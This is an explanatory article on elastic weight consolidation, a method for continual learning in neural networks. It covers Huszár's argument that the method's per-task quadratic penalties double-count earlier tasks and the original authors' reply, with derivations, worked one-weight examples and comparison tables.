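# Huszár's critique of the penalties in elastic weight consolidation, and the authors' reply

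## How elastic weight consolidation justified its penalty in 2017

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on several tasks in sequence while preserving what it learned from earlier ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (PNAS, 2017). While the network trains on a new task, EWC penalizes changes to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that mattered for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty from Bayes' rule for two tasks, then gave a rule for a third task in two sentences. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár disputed that rule later the same year.

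### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on a new one. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits McCloskey and Cohen, and separately Ratcliff, with bringing it to the field's attention around 1990. In one of McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, a small network learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, then trained on the sums that involve a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first list, but more gradually.

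A network of this kind forgets the old sums because it stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Sharing the weights also lets it generalise to new inputs. Training on the new sums adjusts the weights to get those sums right, but nothing in the training keeps the weights at values that also get the old sums right.

Joint training, on the data of all tasks at once, avoids the problem but requires storing all the data, which grows with every task. The problem persists in larger networks. *MSSR* (2026) describes large language models losing earlier skills when developers fine-tune them on one task after another.

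EWC does not use the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed that many different weight settings perform equally well in a large network, so a good solution for a new task B probably exists close to the one already found for task A. EWC therefore keeps the weights near the task A solution while training on B. The researchers compared this constraint to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A. They took inspiration from experiments on mice, which suggest that the brain protects a learned skill by making some of the synapses involved less changeable.

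### The two-task derivation

How stiff should each spring be? For this Kirkpatrick and colleagues turned to probability. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the data of the two tasks. Ordinary training looks for the weights that are most probable given the data, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the data. With both data sets in hand, Bayes' rule gives

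$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given everything seen so far. The posterior after task A, on the right, serves as the prior for task B. This is recursive Bayesian updating, which requires only that the two data sets be independent of each other once the weights are fixed. The constant is $-\log p(D_B \mid D_A)$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote $-\log p(D_B)$ instead. Huszár (2017) corrected this in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, because task A's data carry information about the weights and therefore about task B's data. The error does not affect which weights come out best, since the term does not contain $\theta$. Aich (2021) repeats it in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, a tutorial on the method.

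The term $\log p(D_B \mid \theta)$ is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. All the information about task A is in $\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$, and nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a neural network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which replaces a posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak, with the same curvature there. The steps below follow Huszár, who sets them out more fully than the 2017 paper does.

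Let $\theta_A^*$ be the weights at the end of training on task A. Around that point, expand the negative log posterior to second order:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} + g^\top(\theta - \theta_A^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_A^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_A^*).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If $\theta_A^*$ is a minimum, the gradient there is zero and the middle term drops out, which leaves only the curvature. So the step assumes that training on A reached a minimum. It also assumes that the weights stay close enough to $\theta_A^*$ during task B for the neglected higher-order terms not to matter, and it ignores other weight settings that would solve task A equally well.

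A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a million million entries, so the next step replaces $H$ by something cheaper. Huszár writes it as $H \approx N_A F_A + H_{\text{prior}}$, where $N_A$ is the number of training examples in task A, $F_A$ is the Fisher information matrix and $H_{\text{prior}}$ comes from whatever prior the weights had before any training. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition of its diagonal entries:

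$$F_{A,i} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A^*}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta_A^*}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The Fisher information for weight $i$ is the average squared slope of a label's log probability with respect to that weight, where the inputs come from task A and the labels are drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. Squared slopes can stand in for curvature because the predicted probabilities add up to one. Differentiating that identity twice shows that, averaged over labels drawn from the model, the second derivative of $-\log p$ equals the square of the first derivative. The calculation needs only first derivatives, which backpropagation already supplies, and the result is never negative.

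The substitution is safe only if the network's predicted probabilities match the actual distribution of the labels, because the curvature of the real loss depends on the real labels. Many implementations also take a shortcut and use the real label inside the square, which gives the empirical Fisher. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.99 to the correct one of two classes. The curvature of the loss in the network's raw score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the Fisher value defined above is the same. The empirical version is 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundred times too small. The two Fisher values agree only on average, and only if one label in a hundred is actually the other class. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace much of EWC's weak performance to this shrinkage. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization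 Constraint for Continual Learning*, makes the same point for losses in general, noting that examples the network fits well contribute little to the penalty, although later training can still worsen its predictions on them.

The 2017 paper does not specify whether its experiments used the "true" Fisher or the empirical one, and DeepMind released no official code. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias report learning afterwards that the experiments used the "true" Fisher.

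EWC then keeps only the diagonal of $F_A$, one number per weight, and sets the rest to zero. This assumes that the effect of changing one weight doesn't depend on changes to the others. When that assumption fails, the penalty can block harmless changes and penalize harmful ones too little. For example, suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$ and the two weights currently sum to 1. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the loss unchanged, but the diagonal approximation predicts an increase of 1. Raising both by 1 increases the loss by 2, but the approximation still predicts an increase of 1.

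Taken literally, the derivation multiplies the Fisher values by the sample size $N_A$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced $N_A$ with a tuned number $\lambda$ and dropped the prior. Huszár explains that a Laplace approximation tends to be overconfident with finite data, by an amount that depends on the sample size, so it helps to be able to adjust the penalty's strength. In practice, $\lambda$ also compensates for differences in how people compute the Fisher values. Van de Ven compared five ways of computing them on Split MNIST, a sequence of five tasks with two handwritten digits each. All five methods reached about 99% accuracy at their own best $\lambda$, but some of these best values were orders of magnitude apart, so a value of $\lambda$ copied from one paper into another means little.

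Putting the pieces together and flipping the sign gives the loss that EWC minimises on task B:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_{A,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2.$$

The values $\theta_A^*$ are the penalty's anchor, the point at which it is zero.

The formula replaces task A's data with two numbers per weight: the weight's value at the end of training on task A, and how sharply task A's loss rises as the weight moves away from that value. Huszár calls the penalty a "quadratic proxy" for the loss on task A, which is the best way to read it. Suppose there is a single weight, task A's loss is $\tfrac{3}{2}\theta^2$, with its minimum at 0, and task B's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 4)^2$, with its minimum at 4. Joint training would settle at $\theta = 1$, where the two slopes cancel. EWC, with $\lambda F_A = 3$ and an anchor at 0, also settles at 1, because its penalty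 is then identical to task A's loss. In a real network the two match only near the anchor, and only as well as the approximations above allow.

### What the paper said about a third task

On a third task, C, Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that EWC would try to keep the weights close to those learned for both A and B. One could do so with two separate penalties or with a single one, since "the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty". Their methods section, on the Atari experiments, fits this: every task gets its own penalty, with its "anchor point given by the current value of the parameters" and with the Fisher values times $\lambda$ as its stiffness. Written out, the loss on task C is

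$$L_C(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_{A,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2 + F_{B,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{B,i})^2\right],$$

where $\theta_B^*$ are the weights at the end of task B, which the network reached with the penalty for A already in force.

For each weight, the two penalties add up to a constant plus a single penalty with stiffness $F_{A,i} + F_{B,i}$, centered on the Fisher-weighted average of the two old values. Merging them this way saves memory without changing the training.

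The main text does not derive the penalty for a third task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had derived the two-task penalty from Bayes' rule, approximating the one term they could not compute. When they added a third task, they started from the aim of staying near both old solutions and did not work out the posterior after tasks A and B. Their supplement comes closer to doing so in one special case, a linear network that memorises random patterns. *NORACL* (2026) reproduces that calculation, in which the Fisher values of all past tasks add up and the latest weights hold whatever the network retains of those tasks. Later users followed the main text. Van de Ven and Tolias, for instance, describe EWC as one quadratic penalty for each earlier task, measured from the weights the network had directly after that task.

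### The original experiments

The derivation covered two tasks, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the method on longer sequences. EWC is now used mainly as a baseline for newer methods, and Liu and Chang describe its performance in that role as consistently suboptimal.

For the supervised experiments they used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Each task rearranged the pixels of every image in its own fixed random order, so all tasks were equally hard but each needed a different solution. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, making 20 passes through the data for each. With ordinary gradient descent, the error on the first task climbed steeply as soon as training on the second began. A penalty of equal stiffness on all weights preserved much of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With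 EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) also found that Fisher weighting clearly beat equal weighting in tests where the network is told which task each example belongs to.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with gradient descent plus dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, on a longer sequence of shuffles. Earlier attempts had managed two shuffles at most. EWC's average error grew only modestly as tasks accumulated, while the dropout network's performance deteriorated. For this comparison, they tried 50 random combinations of settings per experiment and reported the best, according to the preprint's appendix (Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016). Their table of MNIST settings lists the learning rate and network size but no value of $\lambda$.

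The Atari experiments were much harder. Each run used ten games, drawn from a pool of 19 that a standard game-playing network (a deep Q-network, or DQN) could master one at a time. The agent played the games in random order and returned to them several times. A game's penalty took effect only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of that game, and the Fisher values came from 100 small batches of stored experience. A hyperparameter search set $\lambda$ to 400 for all games. Besides EWC, the agent had a separate short-term memory for each game, a few game-specific parameters, and a module that identified the game on the screen.

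A score of 0 meant play no better than random, and a score of 10 meant at least human level on all ten games. Each score was an average over ten sets of games, with four random seeds per set. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, since the agent never remembered how to play more than one game. With EWC the agent learned to play several, and telling it which game it was playing improved the score only modestly. The agent with EWC still scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought the Fisher approximation might be one reason, and tested it by adding noise to the weights of trained agents.

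## Huszár's argument for a single penalty, 2017 to 2018

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the Fisher approximation was why their Atari agent fell short of the single-game networks. Huszár pointed to a different problem with how EWC combines the penalties of several past tasks. He accepted the derivation for two tasks but argued that extending it to a third gives one penalty, not two. He made this argument in a blog post, which van de Ven mentions, in a five-page note dated 12 December 2017, and in a letter that PNAS published in February 2018, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*.

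### Bayes' rule with a third task

For task C, Bayes' rule has the same form as before:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B, D_C) = \log p(D_C \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the loss on task C with its sign reversed. The second has to carry everything the network learned from A and B, and nobody can compute it exactly, since task A's data are gone. What remains is the approximation that the network already used while it trained on B:

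$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) \approx L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{h_{A,i}}{2}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad h_{A,i} = \lambda_{\text{prior}} + \lambda_A F_{A,i}.$$

Here $h_{A,i}$ is the stiffness of the penalty on weight $i$, $\lambda_A$ is the penalty strength for task A, and $\lambda_{\text{prior}}$ is the strength of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Huszár kept the prior because it corresponds to weight decay, the common practice of penalizing large weights. Setting $\lambda_{\text{prior}}$ to zero gives EWC.

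Task B's data are about to go too, so Huszár applied the Laplace approximation a second time, to this whole expression, at the weights $\theta_B^*$. The gradient there is zero, because $\theta_B^*$ is the point where training on this very expression ended. That leaves the curvature. The penalty for A is quadratic, so its curvature is $h_{A,i}$ everywhere. The loss on B adds its sample size times its Fisher values, and a tuned number $\lambda_B$ again replaces the sample size. The loss for task C is therefore

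$$L_C(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{h_{B,i}}{2}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{B,i})^2, \qquad h_{B,i} = h_{A,i} + \lambda_B F_{B,i}.$$

The same step works for every later task. If $S$ is the task just before $T$, then the network should train on $T$ by minimizing

$$L_T(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{h_{S,i}}{2}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{S,i})^2, \qquad h_{S,i} = \lambda_{\text{prior}} + \sum_{t \le S} \lambda_t F_{t,i}.$$

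This is the single accumulated penalty. The weights from task A no longer appear in it, but they still influence it because the penalty for A kept $\theta_B^*$ close to them.

The derivation has the same weaknesses as the two-task version, including the assumption that training reached a minimum. The Fisher values for task A also stay fixed at those computed at $\theta_A^*$, however far the weights have moved since, because recomputing them would require task A's data. They are also fixed when each task has a separate penalty.

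Huszár's single penalty needs only the network's latest weights and a running total of Fisher values, which is two numbers per weight however many tasks the network has seen. The original form needs more if it is stored as researchers usually write it. *Three types of incremental learning* (2022), for instance, gives a separate quadratic penalty for each earlier task, with its own Fisher values and anchor. For a network with a million weights, that is 20 million stored numbers after ten tasks, against two million for the single penalty. But memory is not a strong reason to prefer Huszár's form, because the original penalties can also be merged into one by keeping a running Fisher-weighted average of the old anchors, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues pointed out.

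### Counting task A twice

If the prior is ignored, the two forms have the same total stiffness for each weight on task C, $\lambda_A F_{A,i} + \lambda_B F_{B,i}$, so they hold the weights equally tightly. They differ only in their centres. The single penalty is centred at $\theta_B^*$, while the original penalties, once merged, are centred at the average of $\theta_A^*$ and $\theta_B^*$, weighted by stiffness. The original form therefore pulls the weights part of the way back to their values before task B.

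Huszár described using penalties around both $\theta_A^*$ and $\theta_B^*$ as "double-counting the data from task A". The network reached $\theta_B^*$ while being penalized for moving away from $\theta_A^*$, so the penalty around $\theta_B^*$ already accounts for task A's data. Adding a penalty around $\theta_A^*$ counts that data again.

At $\theta_B^*$, the loss on B alone still falls in the direction away from $\theta_A^*$. The network stopped there only because the penalty for A pulled back equally hard. The error enters when the original form replaces the loss on B with a quadratic whose minimum is at $\theta_B^*$. The quadratic has no slope at that point, so nothing in the formula balances the pull towards $\theta_A^*$.

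A case with a single weight makes the size of the error visible. (The example is an illustration and does not come from Huszár.) Let the three tasks have the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-a)^2$, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-b)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-c)^2$, so that each has curvature 1 and its own optimum, and set every $\lambda$ to 1. The quadratic approximation is exact here, so any error comes from the anchors. After task A the weight is at $a$. After task B it is at $(a+b)/2$ under either form, since the two agree for two tasks. After task C they give

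$$\theta_{\text{separate}} = \frac{1.5a + 0.5b + c}{3}, \qquad \theta_{\text{single}} = \frac{a+b+c}{3}.$$

The single penalty gives the solution that joint training would find. If tasks A, B and C have their optima at 0, 1 and 2, that solution is 1, whereas separate penalties give 0.833. Task C has its proper third of the influence under both methods, but separate penalties raise task A's share from a third to a half and reduce task B's from a third to a sixth.

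The imbalance does not fade as more tasks arrive. In this example, separate penalties place each new solution at the unweighted average of the new task's optimum and all the earlier solutions. Task number $k$ therefore has $1/k$ of the total influence when the network has just learned it, and $1/(k(k+1))$ from the next task onward. The first task permanently keeps half of the influence, whereas joint training over $T$ tasks would give it $1/T$. After ten tasks, the shares fall from 50% for the first and 17% for the second to about 1% for the ninth, while the tenth has its correct 10%. Only the first two tasks get more than they should, and the tasks just before the current one fall furthest below their correct share.

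In a real network the distortion varies from weight to weight. For three quadratic tasks with every $\lambda$ at 1, the original penalty's centre is off by

$$\frac{F_A F_B}{(F_A+F_B)^2}$$

times the distance between the optima of A and B, where $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the two curvatures. The fraction is largest, at a quarter, when the curvatures are equal. If one is a hundred times the other, it is about 1%. So double-counting matters most for weights that two tasks both depend on and want at different values, and hardly at all for weights that only one of them uses.

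### Separate penalties with corrected anchors

Huszár did not rule out keeping one penalty per task. Sometimes it is useful, for example when the old data become available again and one wants to improve the approximation for that task. The penalties then need different anchors. He split the single penalty into one quadratic per task, plus one for the prior, and solved for the anchors that leave the sum unchanged:

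$$\tilde\theta_{T,i} = \frac{\left(\sum_{t\le T}\lambda_t F_{t,i} + \lambda_{\text{prior}}\right)\theta^*_{T,i} - \sum_{t<T}\lambda_t F_{t,i}\,\tilde\theta_{t,i}}{\lambda_T F_{T,i}}.$$

The formula in Huszár's note mistakenly omits $\lambda_T$ from the denominator, which matters only when $\lambda_T$ is not 1. In the one-weight example with optima at 0 and 1, the network ends task B at 0.5. The corrected anchor for B is $(2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0)/1 = 1$. This is B's own optimum, even though the network never trained on B without the penalty for A. The original form would put the anchor at 0.5.

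The corrected anchor restores the missing slope by moving the centre of B's quadratic past $\theta_B^*$, in the direction in which the loss on B was still falling, until the quadratic has the right slope at $\theta_B^*$. This can move the anchor a long way. If a weight's Fisher value for B is a hundredth of its value for A, and the weight moved by 0.1 during task B, then with equal $\lambda$ the corrected anchor lies 10 units beyond $\theta_B^*$. The pull on the weight stays moderate because the quadratic's stiffness is so low. But the formula divides by B's Fisher value, so it is undefined when that value is exactly zero. The single penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't require the division.

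With these anchors, each penalty approximates the loss on its own task, up to a constant. Huszár suggested using the penalties to track roughly how performance on each old task changes as new ones arrive. They also make it possible to revisit a data set by dropping its penalty, training on the data as if for the first time with the other penalties in place, and computing a new penalty. The old penalty has to be dropped because it already accounts for the same data. He added that if the network returns to the same task with new data, the old penalty should stay, because the new data are further evidence. This is the case when an agent goes back to an Atari game and plays new rounds.

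Both procedures resemble older statistical methods. Huszár compared the single pass through the tasks to assumed density filtering, which he traced to Opper and Winther's *A Bayesian Approach to On-line Learning* (1998) and to work by Thomas Minka in 2001. That method takes in one piece of data at a time, replaces the resulting posterior with a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and then discards the data. It never goes back to correct early approximation errors. Expectation propagation, which Minka introduced in 2001, keeps a separate approximate term for each piece of data and repeatedly refits each term using the others. Laplace propagation, from a 2004 paper of that name by Eskin, Smola and Vishwanathan, does the same with Laplace approximations. Huszár's scheme for revisiting data sets is closest to Laplace propagation.

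EWC's origins in these methods support Huszár's view of what it should do. In these methods, the term for each data set represents only that data set, and multiplying the terms together gives the approximate posterior. In the original EWC, the penalty anchored at $\theta_B^*$ does not represent task B alone, because $\theta_B^*$ also depends on task A.

### How the order of the tasks matters

The PNAS letter added a small experiment with three linear regression tasks, run in all six possible orders. Huszár chose tasks whose losses were exactly quadratic with diagonal Hessians, and set $\lambda$ to 1. Under these conditions, EWC's approximations introduce no error, and a correct sequential method should match joint training in any task order.

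| Order of the tasks | Combined loss, original penalties | Combined loss, corrected penalties | Combined loss, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | 1.167 | 1 | 1 |
| The other four orders | 1.042 | 1 | 1 |

The corrected penalties match joint training in all six task orders. The original penalties leave a gap in combined loss of 17% in the two worst orders and 4% in the other four.

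The losses on single tasks differ more. At the joint optimum, A and B each have a loss of 0.5. If the network learns A, then B, then C with the original penalties, the weight ends at 2/3. The loss on A is then 0.222, which is 56% lower than at the joint optimum, and the loss on B is 0.889, which is 78% higher. Much of this cancels in the total. Whatever the order, the second task has only a sixth of the influence on the final weight.

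Swapping the first two tasks reverses the direction of the error but not its size. The combined loss rises equally on both sides of the joint optimum, so it depends only on which task comes last. The six possible orders therefore form three pairs, and two of these pairs have the same loss here because C's optimum lies midway between those of A and B. The error is largest when A and B come first, because their optima are the furthest apart.

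An example this simple cannot show how much the anchors matter in a deep network, where the quadratic approximation has errors of its own.

### How tuning can hide the bias

Huszár conceded that larger values of $\lambda$ for later tasks partly offset the advantage of the earlier ones, so if an automatic search sets these values, "we may never observe the order-bias in experiments".

The one-weight example supports Huszár's argument. With separate penalties, $\lambda_A = 0.5$ and $\lambda_B = 1.5$ bring the weight after task C to $(a+b+c)/3$, the joint optimum. But after task B the weight is $(a+2b)/3$, which counts B twice as much as A, and a fourth task would require new values of $\lambda$. A search that scores only the final result would miss both problems.

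A shared $\lambda$, like the 400 that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used for every Atari game, cannot make the tasks count equally. Under separate penalties in the example, task A's optimum counts $2\lambda + 1$ times as much as task B's, so it counts more for any positive $\lambda$. A shared value can still hide this bias. If the optima of A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 2, separate penalties with $\lambda$ at about 0.71 put the weight at 1, as joint training would. This happens because tasks A and C count equally and B's optimum lies midway between theirs, even though task A still counts 2.4 times as much as task B. In a network with many weights, a single $\lambda$ could not match joint training for all of them, though it could still reduce the average error.

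The single penalty also does not protect against a badly chosen $\lambda$. In the same example, at $\lambda = 2$, it counts task A twice as much as task B, while separate penalties count it five times as much. Huszár's correction removes the double-counting, but the tasks are still treated equally only if the penalty strength matches the real curvature of the loss. Two versions of EWC may therefore reach the same average accuracy, each at its own best $\lambda$, and still treat the early and late tasks quite differently. Detecting this requires separate results for each task, with the tasks trained in several different orders.

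## The EWC authors' reply, 2018

PNAS published Huszár's letter together with a response from the EWC authors, *Reply to Huszár: The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid* (2018). They conceded Huszár's mathematical point that their penalties differ from his when there are more than two tasks. They had known this when they wrote the 2017 paper but had not discussed it there. They defended their penalty by saying that they had chosen it from several because it worked best, and they offered some reasons why it might work better than its derivation suggests.

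### What remains of the Bayesian justification

In the reply, the EWC authors described Bayesian reasoning as an inspiration for the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had made a stronger claim in the 2017 paper, writing that EWC "can be grounded in Bayesian approaches to learning" and that the prior for a new task is the posterior given the data from "previous task(s)". This is recursive Bayesian updating, and the bracketed plural extends it to any number of tasks. But in the same discussion they also described the work as mainly an attempt to build an algorithm from neurobiological observations, which gives some support to the looser description in the reply.

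The concession doesn't affect the two-task case, where both forms give the same penalty. From the third task on, the original penalty is a heuristic. In the derivation, λ stands in for a task's sample size, as Huszár explains, so a task with ten times the data should get a stronger penalty. Without the derivation, λ is only a number to tune. There is also less reason to expect better curvature estimates to improve the original method. They bring the single penalty closer to joint training, but in Huszár's regression tasks the original penalties missed the joint solution even though the curvature was exact.

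Still, choosing a method because it works is normal in machine learning, and a rule of thumb can beat a principled method whose assumptions fail. In their other arguments, the EWC authors try to explain why that might happen here.

### Extra weight on old tasks

One of their explanations was that the original penalties give old tasks extra weight, which may compensate for old tasks being harder to remember. This is plausible for the first task, A. By the time the network has learned task C, it has trained on two more tasks since A, and if the penalty for A is too weak, the damage to what it learned about A accumulates.

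But in the one-weight example with ten tasks, the original penalties shift protection from the other seven old tasks to the first two. They act like correctly anchored penalties with λ set to 5 for the first task, 1.67 for the second, 0.83 for the third and 0.11 for the ninth, whereas equal treatment would set λ to 1 for each.

With Huszár's corrected anchors and a separate λ for each task, a researcher could set these strengths explicitly and raise them for whichever tasks the network is forgetting. Hardly anyone would choose the values above on purpose. The original form has the advantage of needing no extra tuning. Searching over nine values of λ takes a lot of computation, and scoring the results requires held-out data from the old tasks, which may no longer be available. But the original form's preference for early tasks depends only on the order in which tasks arrive, and the first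 task is not necessarily the one most in need of protection.

### The Fisher information as a local estimate

The EWC authors next argued that the Fisher information describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. Farther away the loss can rise much faster, so the Fisher value can badly understate how much a weight matters. They concluded that the penalty should stay centered on that point.

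The first part of this is right, and the error can be large. The two-class network in the earlier example gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, which corresponds to a raw score of about 4.6. If later training pushes that score down to 0, the network gives each class a probability of 0.5 and its loss rises by 0.68. A quadratic with the original curvature, 0.0099, predicts a rise of only 0.10.

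The 2017 paper contains an experiment on this point. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single Atari game and added random noise to its weights while it played, drawing fresh noise at every time step over ten full episodes. They compared three kinds of noise:

- equal noise on all weights;
- noise scaled by the inverse of the Fisher information, so that weights with low Fisher values moved most, as EWC would allow;
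- noise only on weights to which, according to the Fisher information, the network's output was completely insensitive.

The agent always tolerated the second kind better than the first, whichever game it had learned, so the Fisher values do carry real information about which weights matter. The third kind should have done no harm at all. Instead it hurt the score as much as the second kind did. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that they were overconfident about some weights being unimportant, and called the reliance on a point estimate "a significant weakness". (They also described the problem as underestimating parameter uncertainty. In the usual sense it is the reverse: a Fisher value that is too low makes the Gaussian too wide, which overstates the uncertainty about that weight.)

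This experiment supports the claim that the Fisher information misses important weights, but it cannot show where the anchor should be. Both forms of the penalty have the same anchor when there is only one past task. Also, if a weight's Fisher value is zero, its penalty is zero wherever the anchor is, so the weight is unprotected.

The second part of the argument has a deeper problem, because Huszár's form does not actually move task A's penalty. For one weight, with each λ absorbed into the Fisher values, the single penalty on task C can be rewritten as

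$$\tfrac{1}{2}F_A(\theta-\theta_A^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}F_B(\theta-\theta_B^*)^2 - F_A(\theta_B^*-\theta_A^*)(\theta-\theta_B^*) + \text{constant}.$$

The first two terms are the original EWC penalties. Task A's penalty is still anchored at $\theta_A^*$, where its Fisher value was computed. The original form leaves out only the third term, the slope of task B's loss at $\theta_B^*$.

A Fisher value that is too low can still give the original form an advantage, since the extra pull towards task A may happen to make up for the penalty being too weak. The table shows this for the one-weight example. It gives each task's share of the influence on the final weight after task C when the Fisher value for A, B or both is half what it should be. Joint training would give each task 33%.

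| Fisher values | Separate penalties: A / B / C | Single penalty: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 50% / 17% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| A's halved | 33% / 27% / 40% | 20% / 40% / 40% |
| B's halved | 50% / 10% / 40% | 30% / 30% / 40% |
| Both halved | 33% / 17% / 50% | 17% / 33% / 50% |

If only A's value is too low, separate penalties come closer to equal shares. This is the best case for the EWC authors' argument, and it may be common, because the weights have usually moved farther from the oldest anchors than from recent ones. If only B's value is too low, separate penalties make matters worse. When both are too low by the same factor, neither form has a clear advantage at first, but doubling λ fully corrects the single penalty and returns separate penalties to 50%, 17% and 33%.

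Liu and Chang instead deal with understated importance by changing the estimate and leaving the anchors alone. After training on a task, they flip the sign of the network's raw scores before computing the gradients that determine each weight's importance, a step they call Logits Reversal. In the two-class example, this raises the squared slope in the raw score from 0.0001 to 0.98, far above the true local curvature. The method therefore also gives up part of the Bayesian derivation to improve performance, but researchers can use it with either form of the penalty.

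### If training stops before it converges

The slope in the third term above is known without extra work only if training on task B has converged. At that point, the slopes of B's loss and of the penalty for A add up to zero, so one can be calculated from the other. If training stops earlier, a remainder $g$ is left, which is the gradient of the whole training loss at the final weights. A correct second-order approximation would keep $g$, either by storing it for each weight or by moving the anchor from $\theta_B^*$ to $\theta_B^* - g/(F_A+F_B)$, where the quadratic approximation has its minimum. Huszár's form omits $g$ and treats the final weights as the optimum.

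The EWC authors were right that this is a weakness of the single penalty, but the original form has a similar one. It assumes that the slope of B's loss alone is zero at $\theta_B^*$, which is false even after perfect convergence unless the penalty for A is flat there. The comparison therefore depends on which of the two slopes is closer to zero when training stops.

Suppose the optima for A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 2, so that training on B should end at 0.5 and joint training on all three tasks would give 1. If training on B stops early, at 0.25, the weight after task C is 0.833 with the single penalty and 0.75 with separate penalties. Both forms give B too little influence, and the separate penalties, which are the original form, give it less. If noise in training instead leaves the weight at 0.75, too far from A, the results are 1.167 and 0.917. Here the separate penalty for A helps, because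 it pulls the weight back toward A's optimum. Training on B starts from A's solution, so stopping early would usually leave a weight short of the optimum, as in the first case, though individual weights in a deep network can also overshoot.

In their 2017 experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not wait for convergence before applying a task's penalty. On MNIST, they gave each task a fixed amount of training. In the Atari experiments, a game's penalty could take effect after 20 million frames, although they had selected games on which a network trained on that game alone could reach human level within 50 million. The agent could therefore still have been improving at a game when its penalty began. The loss also kept changing, because a periodically updated copy of the network supplied the values the agent was learning to predict.

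Training longer on each task would make it safer to drop the first-order term, but the empirical Fisher values shrink as the network fits its data better. According to *Improving Weight Regularization Continual Learning Baselines*, a blog post on EWC and a related method, results from existing implementations significantly understate how well both methods can perform on at least some tasks, because without a small modification the methods fail to learn which weights need protecting.

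### Which form is correct and which works better

Finally, the EWC authors argued that Huszár's derivation needs three assumptions: that the posterior is a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance, that a single point is enough to estimate its variance, and that the network switches tasks only at convergence. All three hold in his regression example but fail in deep networks, so the authors thought the question had to be settled by experiment.

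The EWC authors were right that the regression example cannot settle the question for deep networks. But the original form depends on the same assumptions as the single penalty. It uses the same diagonal Fisher values, computed at the same points, and also treats the end of each task as a minimum. If these assumptions fail, the single penalty is no longer guaranteed to match joint training, but that does not support the original form.

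The EWC authors call the penalty "empirically valid" in the title of their reply, but they give no head-to-head numbers for the two forms. They did not report which alternatives they had tried, on which tasks, or how much better the chosen penalty performed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether they tuned λ separately for each alternative, and a value tuned for one form can put the other at a disadvantage. None of the 2017 experiments compared different anchors either.

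Huszár and the EWC authors mostly answered different questions. Huszár asked which penalty follows from Bayes' rule when there are more than two tasks. His derivation shows that the single penalty does, and the EWC authors did not dispute it. They asked which penalty works better in a deep network, and offered hypotheses and an unpublished comparison. Researchers ran direct comparisons only later.

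The 2017 paper gives some idea of where the two forms might differ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much the Fisher values of two MNIST tasks overlapped in a network with six hidden layers. When the tasks differed only in a shuffled 8-by-8 square at the centre of the image, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. When the shuffled square was 26 by 26 pixels, nearly the whole image, the tasks used largely different weights in the early layers and shared weights mainly near the output. Double-counting has little effect on weights that only one task uses, so fully shuffled MNIST images, the standard test for EWC, may be a poor way to tell the two forms apart. Van de Ven concluded that changing how the Fisher values are computed would probably improve many published EWC results, so a form that does better with one method of computing them might not do better with another.

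## Methods and comparisons since 2018

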